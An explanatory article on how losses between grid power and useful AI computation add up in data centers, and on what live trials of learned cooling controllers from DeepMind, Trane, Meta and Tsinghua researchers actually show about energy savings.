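# How AI improves data center efficiency, and how much computing that adds

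## What happens between the power line and a useful AI calculation?

A data center is a building that houses many computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI companies use data centers to train models and to run finished models for users. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its output. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

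Data center operators now use AI to adjust cooling plants, decide which server runs which job, write faster programs for accelerators and repair wasteful code. Each of these uses reduces a loss, so the possible gain depends on how much a data center loses now, and where.

US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, up from 1.9% in 2018, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study cited in Infobae's *Nvidia afirma que la IA consume solo el 70% de energía* (2026). Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $226 billion on capital investment in 2025. Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that, at that scale, each percentage point of GPU capacity a large operator recovers is worth millions of dollars.

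### From the grid to the servers

Electricity reaches the site at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, batteries provide backup during outages, and converters turn the power into the low-voltage direct current that chips need. Every conversion gives off some heat. Nearly all the power that reaches the chips also becomes heat, and pumps, fans and often chillers use more electricity to remove it.

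Site power is everything the data center draws, in megawatts (MW). IT power is the part that reaches servers, storage and network equipment. The industry compares the two using power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total site energy divided by IT energy. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the example of a PUE of 2.0, where every watt of computing requires another watt for cooling and power delivery. PUE overhead is PUE minus 1, so a site with a PUE of 1.25 uses a quarter of a watt of overhead for each watt of IT power.

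Current PUE values vary considerably, partly because of how they are averaged. The 2026 survey in Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) found a mean of 1.52 across facilities. Weighting facilities by size lowers it to 1.36, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Google's fleet averages 1.09. The 2026 campus figures in Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* range from a quarterly 1.04 at Lancaster, Ohio, to 1.26 in London, where the company does not yet have a full year of data. Out of 100 MW of site power, servers receive about 66 MW at the unweighted survey average and about 92 MW at Google's fleet average.

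PUE doesn't track electricity past the server's power supply, so a data center full of machines that compute nothing of value can have an excellent PUE. Tom's Hardware's *Software could be the easiest fix for hyperscalers' AI power squeeze* also notes this limit. The remaining losses, which are larger, happen inside the machines.

### From installed chips to work that survives

AI computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format with a movable decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a teraFLOP per second (TFLOP/s) is a trillion FLOP/s. "Compute" means the amount of this calculation available to train and run models.

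An accelerator's theoretical peak speed follows from its design. Pedersen and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, because it has 132 processing blocks that each perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. The newer GB200 peaks at 2,500 TFLOP/s. Peak speed per watt of IT power is the first measure of how much computing a site's electricity can support. Those watts must include each chip's share of the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and network switches around it.

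An installed chip does nothing until a scheduler assigns it to a job. Large training jobs need all of their chips at once, often in a particular physical arrangement, so a few hundred free chips scattered across a hall may be of no use to a job that needs them side by side. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Google's TPU time in which a job had every chip it needed was above 95% for jobs of all sizes. Other operators hold some chips in reserve. Reflection AI, which trained an open-weight model called Beam, gave its main job 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as warm spares running low-priority work, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

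The thousands of chips in a training run move through each step together, so one faulty machine can halt the whole job. The software regularly saves the model's state in a file called a checkpoint, and after a crash the run resumes from the last one. Any work the chips did since that checkpoint is lost. Goodput is the share of a job's machine time that produces lasting progress, excluding time lost to failures, restarts and waiting.

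Beam's pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, ran on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days with a goodput of 77.0%. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times. Detecting the failure, clearing the job away and rescheduling it took a median of 5.5 minutes, and restarting the trainer took a median of 4.2 more. Reflection's figure also counts as lost the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work; without them, goodput was about 83%. For the last fifth of the training steps, the engineers relaunched the job with a batch of accumulated fixes, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which is 26% more retained progress per hour from the same machines.

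### The gap between peak speed and actual speed

A chip that is switched on, assigned to a job and free of faults still runs far below its peak. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, measures the gap: the useful operations a model performs per second, divided by the theoretical peak of the chips. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) writes it as

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

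where a token is a word or fragment of a word. Beam makes a convenient example. The model uses about 23.4 billion of its parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on each token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter, so one token costs about 140 billion FLOP. Reflection took 2,250 TFLOP/s as the peak of each chip and reported an MFU of 21% in steady running. That works out at some 3,400 tokens per second per chip.

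Some of the other 79% was never available, because chips slow their clocks to stay within power and temperature limits. When Pedersen and colleagues ran one large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, the clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, compared with the 1,830 used to calculate the advertised peak. The slower clock limits the chip to about 74% of that peak. Other losses depend on software. An accelerator runs a model as a long sequence of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel cuts a matrix into tiles of fixed size and, when the matrix doesn't divide evenly, fills up the last tile with zeros, which adds wasted arithmetic. This waste averages 2 to 3% for large, well-aligned matrices but can exceed 50% for small ones.

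Waiting matters more. Many operations need little arithmetic but a lot of data, so the arithmetic units sit idle while numbers arrive from memory or another chip. During these waits, MFU falls, but "GPU utilization", the percentage on most monitoring dashboards, can stay high because it measures whether the chip is busy, not how much useful work it does. Reflection's engineers found that one kernel, which rescales numbers between layers of the model, occupied so much of the chip that it delayed communication with other chips. Using a different kernel for the same operation cut the time per training step by 10%. At Nvidia, a robotics group had left a debugging option on in a job using 256 GPUs. After the group removed it, the chips' measured utilization rose 2.5 times.

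### The product

These losses multiply:

useful FLOP/s = (site power ÷ PUE) × peak FLOP/s per watt of IT power × share of accelerators in use × goodput × MFU

The factors multiply because each applies to what the previous one left. Wongpanich and colleagues built their measure of Google's fleet this way. Their first term divides the time in which jobs hold all the chips they need by the fleet's total chip time. The second divides the time that produced saved progress by the time the jobs held their chips, and the third compares the calculation's ideal duration with its actual duration. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also multiplies the last two factors, as goodput and MFU. It divides the model's own compute by their product to get the hardware compute a run consumes.

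An illustrative site with round numbers:

| Stage | Factor | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | | 100 MW |
| IT power, after cooling and power delivery | ÷ 1.25 | 80 MW |
| Peak speed of the installed chips | × 1 TFLOP/s per watt | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Chips assigned to jobs | × 0.95 | 7.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Progress kept (goodput) | × 0.90 | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Actual speed (MFU) | × 0.40 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

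One TFLOP/s per watt would allow about a kilowatt of IT power for each H100, including supporting equipment, so this site would hold about 80,000 H100s. It could repeat Beam's pretraining, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on parameter and token counts, in a day and a half. The formula also works for the actual run. Multiplying 6,144 chips by their peak speed, 21.9 days, the 77% goodput and the 18% MFU averaged over all executed steps gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 10% of the estimate from parameters and tokens.

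Because the factors in the table multiply together, a 1% improvement in any of them raises the result by 1%. (For PUE, which is in the denominator, the improvement is a cut of about 1%.) But people quote gains on different bases. Raising MFU from 40% to 41% is a gain of one percentage point, and it increases the site's useful computing by 2.5%. A cooling system that cuts the PUE overhead by 10% lowers a site's PUE from 1.25 to 1.225, which adds only 2%. At Google's PUE of 1.09, even perfect cooling and lossless power delivery would add only 9%.

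The factors also affect one another. Wongpanich and colleagues explain that when a better compiler shortens the calculation itself, start-up and checkpointing take up a larger share of the total time, so measured goodput falls slightly. Reflection saw a similar effect with Beam, whose training speed took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal level after each restart. The company counted this slow recovery in MFU, which is why average MFU was 18% and the steady value was 21%. A claim about one factor is therefore most reliable when the operator also reports total output before and after the change.

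### Nvidia's estimate, and how fast real runs go

In October 2026, at an event held by Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, Nvidia vice president Rod Evans described how a one-gigawatt data center uses its electricity. According to Infobae, he said 20% goes to cooling, power distribution and conversion, and another 10% to badly configured racks, failures and restarts, which leaves at most 70% for AI work. The 60% in the title of Cawley (2026), *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, is the low end of the same estimate.

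Evans's figures are close to those for the illustrative site. Losing 20% of the power before the servers corresponds to a PUE of 1.25, and losing 10 of the remaining 80 points leaves 87.5% of that remainder, compared with 85.5% from multiplying the table's 95% and 90%. Evans gave no data set to support the figures, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in them. Its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites the 60% figure to introduce power-management software that the company says can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. Evans added that a customer who contracts for 100 MW will, with luck, be able to use 93 MW. Site power in the formula therefore has to mean usable power.

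The 70% also overstates efficiency, because it counts the electricity that reaches working accelerators but not how fast they calculate. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of Nvidia's own large clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35 to 50% they describe as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU. A separate set of 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025 averaged 25.1%. In The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, Stephanie Palazzolo reported that xAI, which had some 500,000 GPUs, had an MFU of around 11%, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival called that figure appallingly low, but also said that most competitors find it hard to pass 40%.

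Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining when they convert FLOP into dollars for the research group Epoch AI. They assume less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from scores, because much of that work is generating text, which uses the arithmetic units poorly. Experiments also tend to have lower utilization than final training runs, with more failed jobs and idle gaps between them. So the 40% in the table describes a well-tuned run. At 20%, which looks nearer to ordinary practice, the same 100 MW yields 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

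Comparing MFU across companies is still risky. The operation count comes from a formula that engineers must update when the model's design changes. One job on 288 GPUs appeared to run at 54%, among the best in Nvidia's fleet, but the figure fell to 18% once engineers corrected the formula. MFU also depends on which peak is used, because the H100 can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 TFLOP/s per H100 for training in an 8-bit format, which is 37% of the 16-bit peak or 19% of the 8-bit peak. The time a fixed job takes before and after an optimization is a better measure of its effect.

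Even if such errors are large, MFU has more room for improvement than any other factor. Raising it from 20% to 40% doubles a site's output, far more than better cooling could add at a modern site.

### What counts as AI, and what counts as efficiency

Most of the software that makes data centers efficient involves no AI. Google's scheduler fits jobs of different shapes into the free chips, a version of the old problem of packing boxes into a truck. Its XLA compiler uses rules written by engineers to translate a model into instructions for a particular chip. Wongpanich and colleagues credit XLA with a sevenfold speed-up over earlier records on one standard benchmark. Nvidia's cuBLAS library uses built-in rules of thumb to pick a kernel based on a matrix's shape and number format.

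AI is used in three other ways. A learned controller uses a model or policy fitted to data, instead of fixed rules, to set a plant's controls, such as pump speeds and water temperatures, so it mainly affects PUE. In program search, a language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores them, and the search builds on the best ones. Kernels and scheduling rules suit this method because a computer can time or simulate them. The result is often ordinary code that runs without AI. A language-model agent receives a goal, such as finding out why a service uses so much processor time, and decides which files to read, which tools to run and what fix to propose.

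These should be kept separate from conventional engineering when assigning credit. Reflection attributes its jump in goodput to better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint schedule and stricter hardware checks, none of which needed a learned controller, a program search or an agent. An AI system that achieved the same on a neglected cluster would have produced a real saving, but a few good engineers could have done so too, so the fair baseline for AI is a competently run data center.

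Better training algorithms should be counted separately. The formula measures how many useful operations a site performs per second, while an algorithmic improvement reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given result and leaves the site's FLOP/s unchanged. Epoch AI also tracks algorithmic progress separately from hardware prices and training budgets. Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses under 5% of them on any one token. This cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of about 21 compared with using them all, without making any data center more efficient.

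The two accounts are connected, because a design that needs fewer operations can run less efficiently on the chips. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, one test run's MFU was high enough to get about 1.2 times as much model computation as another from the same hardware in the same time. A design that needed 10% fewer operations but ran at the slower rate would have finished later than the faster run.

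## How do learned controllers run cooling plants, and what have trials shown?

Cooling uses more energy than anything else in a data center except the servers, according to Meta's 2024 account of its own cooling software. Operators can reduce that energy use by buying better equipment or by choosing better settings for the equipment they already have, as learned controllers aim to do.

### What an operator can adjust

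In a common design, air units in the server room blow hot exhaust air across pipes of cold water and return the cooled air to the servers. The warmed water flows to a central plant, where chillers (large refrigeration machines) move its heat into a separate loop of condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to outdoor cooling towers, which cool it by evaporation. On cold days, some plants can switch off the chillers' compressors and use the outdoor cold directly, which engineers call free cooling.

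Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a plant of this kind with three chillers and 12 settings. An operator or a program can choose the water temperature at each chiller, how many chillers, towers and pumps run, how fast the condenser water flows, how cold the towers make it, and the pressure in the chilled-water pipes. Two more settings apply only to free cooling. The server room has its own settings. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a room that had 11 air units, each with a fan speed and a water valve to set, for a total of 22 settings.

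The same amount of cooling can use very different amounts of electricity depending on these choices. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but use roughly a quarter of the power. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, running two chillers took more power than running one when the load was about 200 tons, but less when it was 800 tons. (A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kW of heat.) Running the tower fans faster makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers need less power, but the best balance between tower and chiller power shifts with the load, temperature and humidity.

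### Why fixed rules miss savings

Most plants follow a "sequence of operations", written rules that set when each machine turns on and its target temperature or flow. Simple feedback loops then hold each machine to its target, usually with a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the change in the error (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). A PID controller can hold water at 45°F very well, but it can't determine whether 45°F was a good target.

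In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) gave three reasons why the written rules fall short. The machines affect one another in nonlinear ways that formulas and intuition often fail to capture. Nobody can write a rule for every combination of weather and load. And each site has its own layout and climate, so rules tuned for one may work poorly at another. In practice, engineers use coarse rules, such as those at Luo and colleagues' site, which held the condenser water at a constant target.

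Server rooms also have a coordination problem. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 paper by Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google, described a floor with many dozens of air units, each under its own PID controller. Because the controllers worked separately, some units could do little while others ran at full capacity to compensate. Another layer of software used rules of thumb to rebalance them. Operators also leave generous safety margins, since an overheated server hall costs far more than some wasted fan power.

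### One control cycle

Luo and colleagues published most of the details of the system they built, so it is a good one to follow step by step. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at Trane, which supplies building cooling and control systems. The core algorithm resembles the one DeepMind had earlier used in Google's data centers.

Every five minutes the software reads 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. It then generates up to 100,000 candidate combinations of the 12 settings. Most are close to the current settings, a few are further away, and all stay within 59 fixed limits that the engineers had agreed with the facility managers.

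Ten neural networks evaluate each candidate. They share a design but start from different random values, so they tend to agree where the training data are plentiful and to scatter where they are thin. Each predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value that 24 other readings will reach, such as the temperature of the water supply. For every prediction the software takes the average of the ten, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which serves as a measure of doubt. It keeps a candidate only if, for each reading with an upper limit u,

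μ(reading) + σ(reading) ≤ u

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. A candidate with a predicted peak of 44.5°F survives if the networks differ by 0.2°F, but not if they differ by 0.8°F. Among the survivors, the software normally picks the one with the lowest

μ(power) + σ(power)

so a doubtful saving loses to a slightly smaller one that the networks agree on. About 5% of the time it explores instead. It subtracts σ rather than adding it, which favors settings that might turn out better than anything in the data so far. The plant's own control system checks the chosen settings, and can modify them, before they reach the machines. Five minutes later the cycle starts again, and each day the networks retrain on everything collected up to then.

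To protect the chillers, the plant allows one to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. A 15-minute forecast is too short to judge whether the remaining chillers will be enough for that long, so the engineers wrote ordinary rules for the number of chillers and left the other settings to the networks.

The learned part still found savings that the rules had missed. It often made the condenser water colder, which used more energy at the cooling towers but saved more at the chillers. It also compensated for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the chiller delivered water at 43°F when set to 45°F, which was colder than needed. The software set the chiller to 47°F, and the water came out at 45°F.

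A bad setting could shut down a data center, so the safeguards matter as much as the predictions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight for Google's system. The software discards low-confidence actions. A system in the cloud checks the rest against the operators' list of constraints, and a separate system at the plant checks them against its own list. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant contact while a monitor watches for violations. If one occurs, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a jolt, and can run on its old rules. Human operators can take over at any time. Trane's version also gave up control when no candidate setting passed the tests, and a person then had to flip a switch to turn it back on.

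Safety limits reduce the savings. Gamble and Gao deliberately kept their system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, had trouble with limits that nobody had previously needed to write down precisely. Some contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others ruled out settings routinely used under the old rules, so the engineers had to go back to Trane to relax them.

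### DeepMind's trials, 2016 to 2022

The best-known result dates from 2016, when DeepMind's software only gave advice and human operators carried it out. Evans and Gao trained one group of networks on past sensor data to predict a data center's future PUE. They trained two more groups to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that they could reject advice that would break a limit. They tested the system at a live Google site by turning the recommendations on and off. They reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, equivalent to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, and the lowest PUE the site had recorded.

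That is a large effect, and the published graph shows PUE dropping when the recommendations start and jumping back when they stop. But the graph covers a single "typical day", and the post gives neither the number of test days nor any adjustment for weather. It also describes the 40% as a consistent result in one place and as "up to" 40% in another. The figure is best read as what one site achieved under test, before anyone had tried to run such a system for a year.

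Operators told DeepMind that following the advice took too much work, so the next version set the controls itself. By August 2018 it was running in several Google data centers. Gamble and Gao compared the plants' kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling with the level before AI control. The improvement was 12% when autonomous control began and about 30% nine months later, while training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million.

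Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the extra data. That is plausible, but a comparison with the past can't separate the effect of the data from other changes at the plants over the same months, such as maintenance or new equipment. Their measure is a trailing 12-month figure, which partly evens out the seasons, and dividing by tons of cooling accounts for changes in load. Neither step fully corrects for an unusually mild year. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Googles Data Center Cooling* (2018) said that much of Google's data on the system was still unpublished.

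The 2022 trial with Trane had a much stronger design, but it took place in commercial buildings. One plant cooled part of a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the existing rules alternated daily, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch, because one controller could leave the water unusually warm or cold for the next. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within its limits about as often as the rules did.

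Before the test, the engineers had also tuned the old rules, so the AI had to beat an improved version. Engineers can improve rules if they make the effort, although Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, said of the 2018 system that "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the AI would probably save more at an average plant, but part of that extra saving would come from fixing neglected settings, which doesn't require AI.

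It is harder to judge how well the 9% and 13% savings would carry over to data centers. Cooling demand in a commercial building varies with the number of people inside, while in Google's data centers it stays fairly steady. Both tests also ran between the hot and cool seasons. The AI saved most in cool weather at low load and least in hot weather, when the machines were close to full capacity and it had few options. Savings over a full year that included a hot summer could therefore be lower.

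### Three ways to learn a plant

DeepMind's controller learned from the plant it was running. Learning this way is slow because one plant produces only about 300 five-minute records a day, yet the facility managers expected the software to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks. Other teams have tried to learn more from short experiments, simulators or past records.

**Model-predictive control.** A controller of this type uses an explicit model to forecast several steps ahead, works out the best sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then repeats the calculation with new readings. *Optimal control of a data center chilled water plant with deep Q-network* describes the method as held back by its need for extensive historical data and highly accurate models. The 2018 trial by Lazic and colleagues weakens that objection, at least for server rooms. Their model was a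 plain linear equation:

x[t] = Σ Aₖ x[t−k] + Σ Bₖ u[t−k] + C d[t−1], for k = 1 to 5

Here x stands for the temperatures and air pressures in the room, u for the fan speeds and valve openings, and d for the server load and the temperature of the incoming water, which the controller can't change. Each time step is 30 seconds. To estimate the matrices A, B and C, the software made small random changes to every fan and valve, within a safe range, for three hours. Engineers normally need weeks to set up cooling control for a new floor.

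The team ran the controller for one day and compared it with a week of PID control, using only the periods when both held their targets, about 74% of the data. The sum of the squared control settings, which the controller was designed to minimize, was 18% lower than under PID control. The cost of fan power and water was 6% lower. A second version, which directly controlled the temperature of the air at the servers, saved about 9%. Lazic and colleagues wrote that measuring these savings precisely would take longer experiments. PID control was cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cold.

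In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for each result, and adjusts its policy to score higher. In a simulator, it can make mistakes safely. Meta built a physics-based simulator of its data centers that includes their geometry, construction materials, equipment and control strategies. The training software starts from historical conditions, tests possible airflow settings in the simulator, and trains the policy on the settings that score best. The training can cover heat waves absent from the records, and it can prepare a controller for a newly opened building.

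Most of Meta's existing data centers cool with outside air instead of the kind of chilled-water plant described above. They mist the air with water when it is too hot or dry, and large fans push it through the server hall. The learned policy controls one setting, the amount of air supplied. Meta began a live pilot in one region in 2021. It reported in 2024 that the policy had cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average, compared with the previous control logic, while keeping temperatures within the permitted range. Because fan power varies with the cube of airflow, a 20% cut in power needs only about 7% less air.

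Many other results come only from simulations. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018), an IBM team reported a 22% improvement in a simulated data center over the controller that comes with EnergyPlus, a free program for modeling energy use in buildings. In April 2026, Penn State researchers announced software that cut cooling energy by just over 24% in a simulated data center in Houston (Tkacik, *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers*, 2026). It also raised the site's profit from mining Bitcoin by more than 8%, because it took electricity and Bitcoin prices into account when it set the cooling. The lead professor, Wangda Zuo, co-founded a company that sells the technology and has a contract to install it at a data center in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where measurements would provide stronger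 evidence than the Houston simulation.

The simulator is the weak point. Zhan and colleagues argue that even carefully calibrated models of a server room differ so much from the real room that policies trained on them are nearly unusable. Meta's pilot suggests this is too pessimistic when the controller adjusts a single airflow setting in a building whose design the operator knows in detail, but coordinating 22 fans and valves is harder.

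**Learning from past logs alone.** Operators already store years of sensor readings, and training on them puts no equipment at risk. But the logs record what the old rules did, which was often the same thing every day. When Luo and colleagues first trained networks on such data, the energy forecasts hardly changed when the proposed settings did. The forecasts could still be accurate, since the settings had rarely varied, but they were useless for choosing between settings. The team eventually discarded the old records, although there were about ten times as many of them as there were from the AI's own control. Lazic and colleagues had the same problem with a model trained on a week of logs from PID controllers. It held its targets less closely and cost about 7% more to run than a model trained on three hours of small random changes to the controls, despite having 56 times as much data.

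Zhan and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, set out to learn from logs in spite of this. They had 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data center in China that hosts a large video-sharing site. They scored each recorded moment roughly as follows:

score = constant − a × Σ(fan speed)³ − b × Σ(valve opening) − penalties for air near or above its temperature limits

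Training pushes the policy toward high scores but penalizes actions far from those in the logs, because its estimates for such actions would be guesswork. Two pieces of prior knowledge partly make up for the logs' lack of variety. First, the model of the room links each sensor to the air units near it. Second, the model must describe temperature changes consistently whether time runs forward or backward, a symmetry found in basic physical laws. This requirement makes it less likely to fit accidental patterns in the logs.

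The resulting controller ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024, first with four air units in each room and finally with all ten or eleven. Zhan and colleagues found that the air units used 14 to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under PID control, with no temperature violations. They call this a saving in the cooling system, but the figure excludes the chillers, cooling towers and water pumps. The air units drew about 25 to 37 kW in rooms where the servers drew 550 to 610 kW, so the saving is around 1% of the servers' energy.

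The policy worked mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly, which could have moved the load to the chillers. The team compared the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water before and after switching over, and neither changed noticeably. This is some evidence that the load didn't move to the chillers, but these checks didn't measure the chillers' power.

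A larger weakness is that the 20 and 21% figures come from runs between September and November, while the PID baseline in the same table comes from two days in May. In a better test, the policy controlled four units for 14 days in June, and the units then returned to PID control for the next 14. The ratio was lower under the policy at every level of server load.

The researchers also ran rival methods on a small test rig with 22 servers, including the model-predictive method of Lazic and colleagues. Two of the rival learning methods used little energy but let the air at the servers get too warm, so a reported cooling saving means little without the temperatures.

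### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Live trial | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao, 2016: one Google data center | Same site with the recommendations off | One typical day shown | 40% less cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao, 2018: several Google data centers | The plants' past performance | Nine months | 12%, rising to about 30%, less energy per ton of cooling |
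| Lazic and colleagues, 2018: one server floor | Separate PID controllers | One day against one week | 6 to 9% lower cost of fan power and water |
| Luo and colleagues, 2022: two commercial buildings | Tuned rules on alternate days | Three months each | 9% and 13% less plant energy |
| Meta, 2024: one data center region | Previous airflow logic | Pilot from 2021 | 20% less supply-fan energy, 4% less water |
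| Zhan and colleagues, 2025: two server rooms | PID at similar server load | 2,000 hours in total | 14 to 21% less air-unit energy per unit of server energy |

The percentages in the last column are shares of different things. Meta's 20% applies to one set of fans, and DeepMind's 40% to everything that cooled a building. The 18% and 6% are also shares of different things, though both come from the same day of model-predictive control. All of these figures would be much smaller as shares of the whole site's electricity.

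Weather and load affect the results more than a short test can reveal, and their effects vary between sites. The controller in Trane's buildings did best at low load in cool weather, while the ones that Lazic and Zhan tested on server floors did best at high load. A pilot run in a favorable month will therefore overstate the savings for the full year. Switching a system on and off within a day reduces this problem, but because water and buildings store heat, a controller can look good for an hour by using cooling left over from the previous controller. Avoiding that error made the two-hour gaps in the Trane trial worth the lost data.

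The baseline may matter most. Zhan and colleagues note that operators had seldom adjusted the temperature targets behind the old PID controllers, and several of the fans had run at nearly constant speed for long periods. Only the Trane trial is reported to have tuned the old rules first, and its savings are among the smallest in the table. One would expect this if part of the usual saving comes from beating a poor baseline, but six trials with different plants and measures can't prove it.

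Most academic results come from simulations, which adds to the uncertainty. *Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization*, a 2025 systematic review by Kahil, Sharma and colleagues, found 65 journal articles on the subject, 14 of which dealt with cooling alone. Only one of the 14 tested its controller in a working data center, a meteorological center in Inner Mongolia where the software adjusted ventilation tiles. Five compared their controllers with the EnergyPlus default, and a well-run plant may well do better than that default. The review covered only journals, not company reports or conference papers, so live trials are somewhat more common than one in 14. The review also found no standard way of reporting savings. Some articles give a percentage of energy, others a change in PUE or cost.

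*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers (2026)*, a survey from September, likewise concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. It adds that researchers who build accurate forecasting models rarely measure how much energy the forecasts save.

Successful trials are more likely to be published, which makes the published record look better than it should. Kahil and colleagues list publication bias among the threats to their own review, and companies have even less reason than academics to write up a pilot that saved nothing. In every trial in the table, the controller's builders or their employer also measured the saving. The numbers aren't necessarily wrong, but the average published saving is probably higher than what the next operator will get.

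Uptime Intelligence, which advises the data center industry, takes a similar view in *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026). It warns that the double-digit savings often quoted are not always comparable and may have little relevance to an operator's own facility. It also notes that people still cite Google's 40% from 2016 as the benchmark. An operator who wants a figure for planning would do better to repeat the Trane design on site, tuning the existing rules, alternating them with the AI day by day, and continuing through a summer.

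## How much electricity is left for better cooling control to save?

A cooling controller can only save energy used for cooling, so the same percentage cut in cooling energy saves much less electricity at an efficient data center than at a wasteful one. Some press coverage of DeepMind's 2016 trial at Google overlooked this.

### Fifteen percent of what?

*DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), the version of the announcement on Google's own blog, equated the 40% cut in cooling energy with a 15% reduction in PUE overhead. Many reporters dropped the word "overhead". Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016), a Bloomberg story, reported a 15% improvement in PUE itself. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) and ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks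 to AI* reported a 15% drop in overall energy use.

At Google's average PUE that year, 1.12, cutting the overhead by 15% saves about 1.6% of the site's total energy. The overhead falls from 0.12 to 0.102 units for every unit the servers use, so the total falls from 1.12 to 1.102. The 15% can't be a cut in PUE itself, because that would give 0.95, and PUE can't go below 1.0. It can't be a cut in total energy either, because the overhead was only 11% of the total.

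The general rule is

share of site energy saved = share of cooling energy saved × cooling's share of the overhead × (PUE − 1) ÷ PUE

Evans and Gao's two percentages imply that cooling made up 37.5% of the overhead at their test site, since 40% of 37.5% is 15%. Electrical losses and other uses made up the rest. Google's overhead includes electricity that pump and fan settings can't reduce, such as that used in substations, water treatment, offices, cafeterias and gyms. Google wrote in 2013 that it could report a PUE of 1.06 or less by leaving such things out.

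Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Bloomberg that the system had cut power use by "several percentage points", which looks high. In mid-2016, the yearly PUE of Google's campuses ranged from 1.09 in Belgium to 1.21 in Singapore. A 15% cut in overhead would have saved 1.2% of the Belgian campus's electricity and 2.6% of the Singapore campus's.

Other comparisons also look larger when they count only overhead energy. Google says its data centers use about 84% less overhead energy than the industry average, a PUE of 1.56. That is correct, but they use 30% less total energy for the same servers. Evans and Gao also wrote that Google was getting around 3.5 times as much computing from the same energy as five years earlier. Over roughly that period, its fleet PUE fell from 1.14 to 1.12, so almost none of the improvement came from cooling or power delivery.

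### The ceiling

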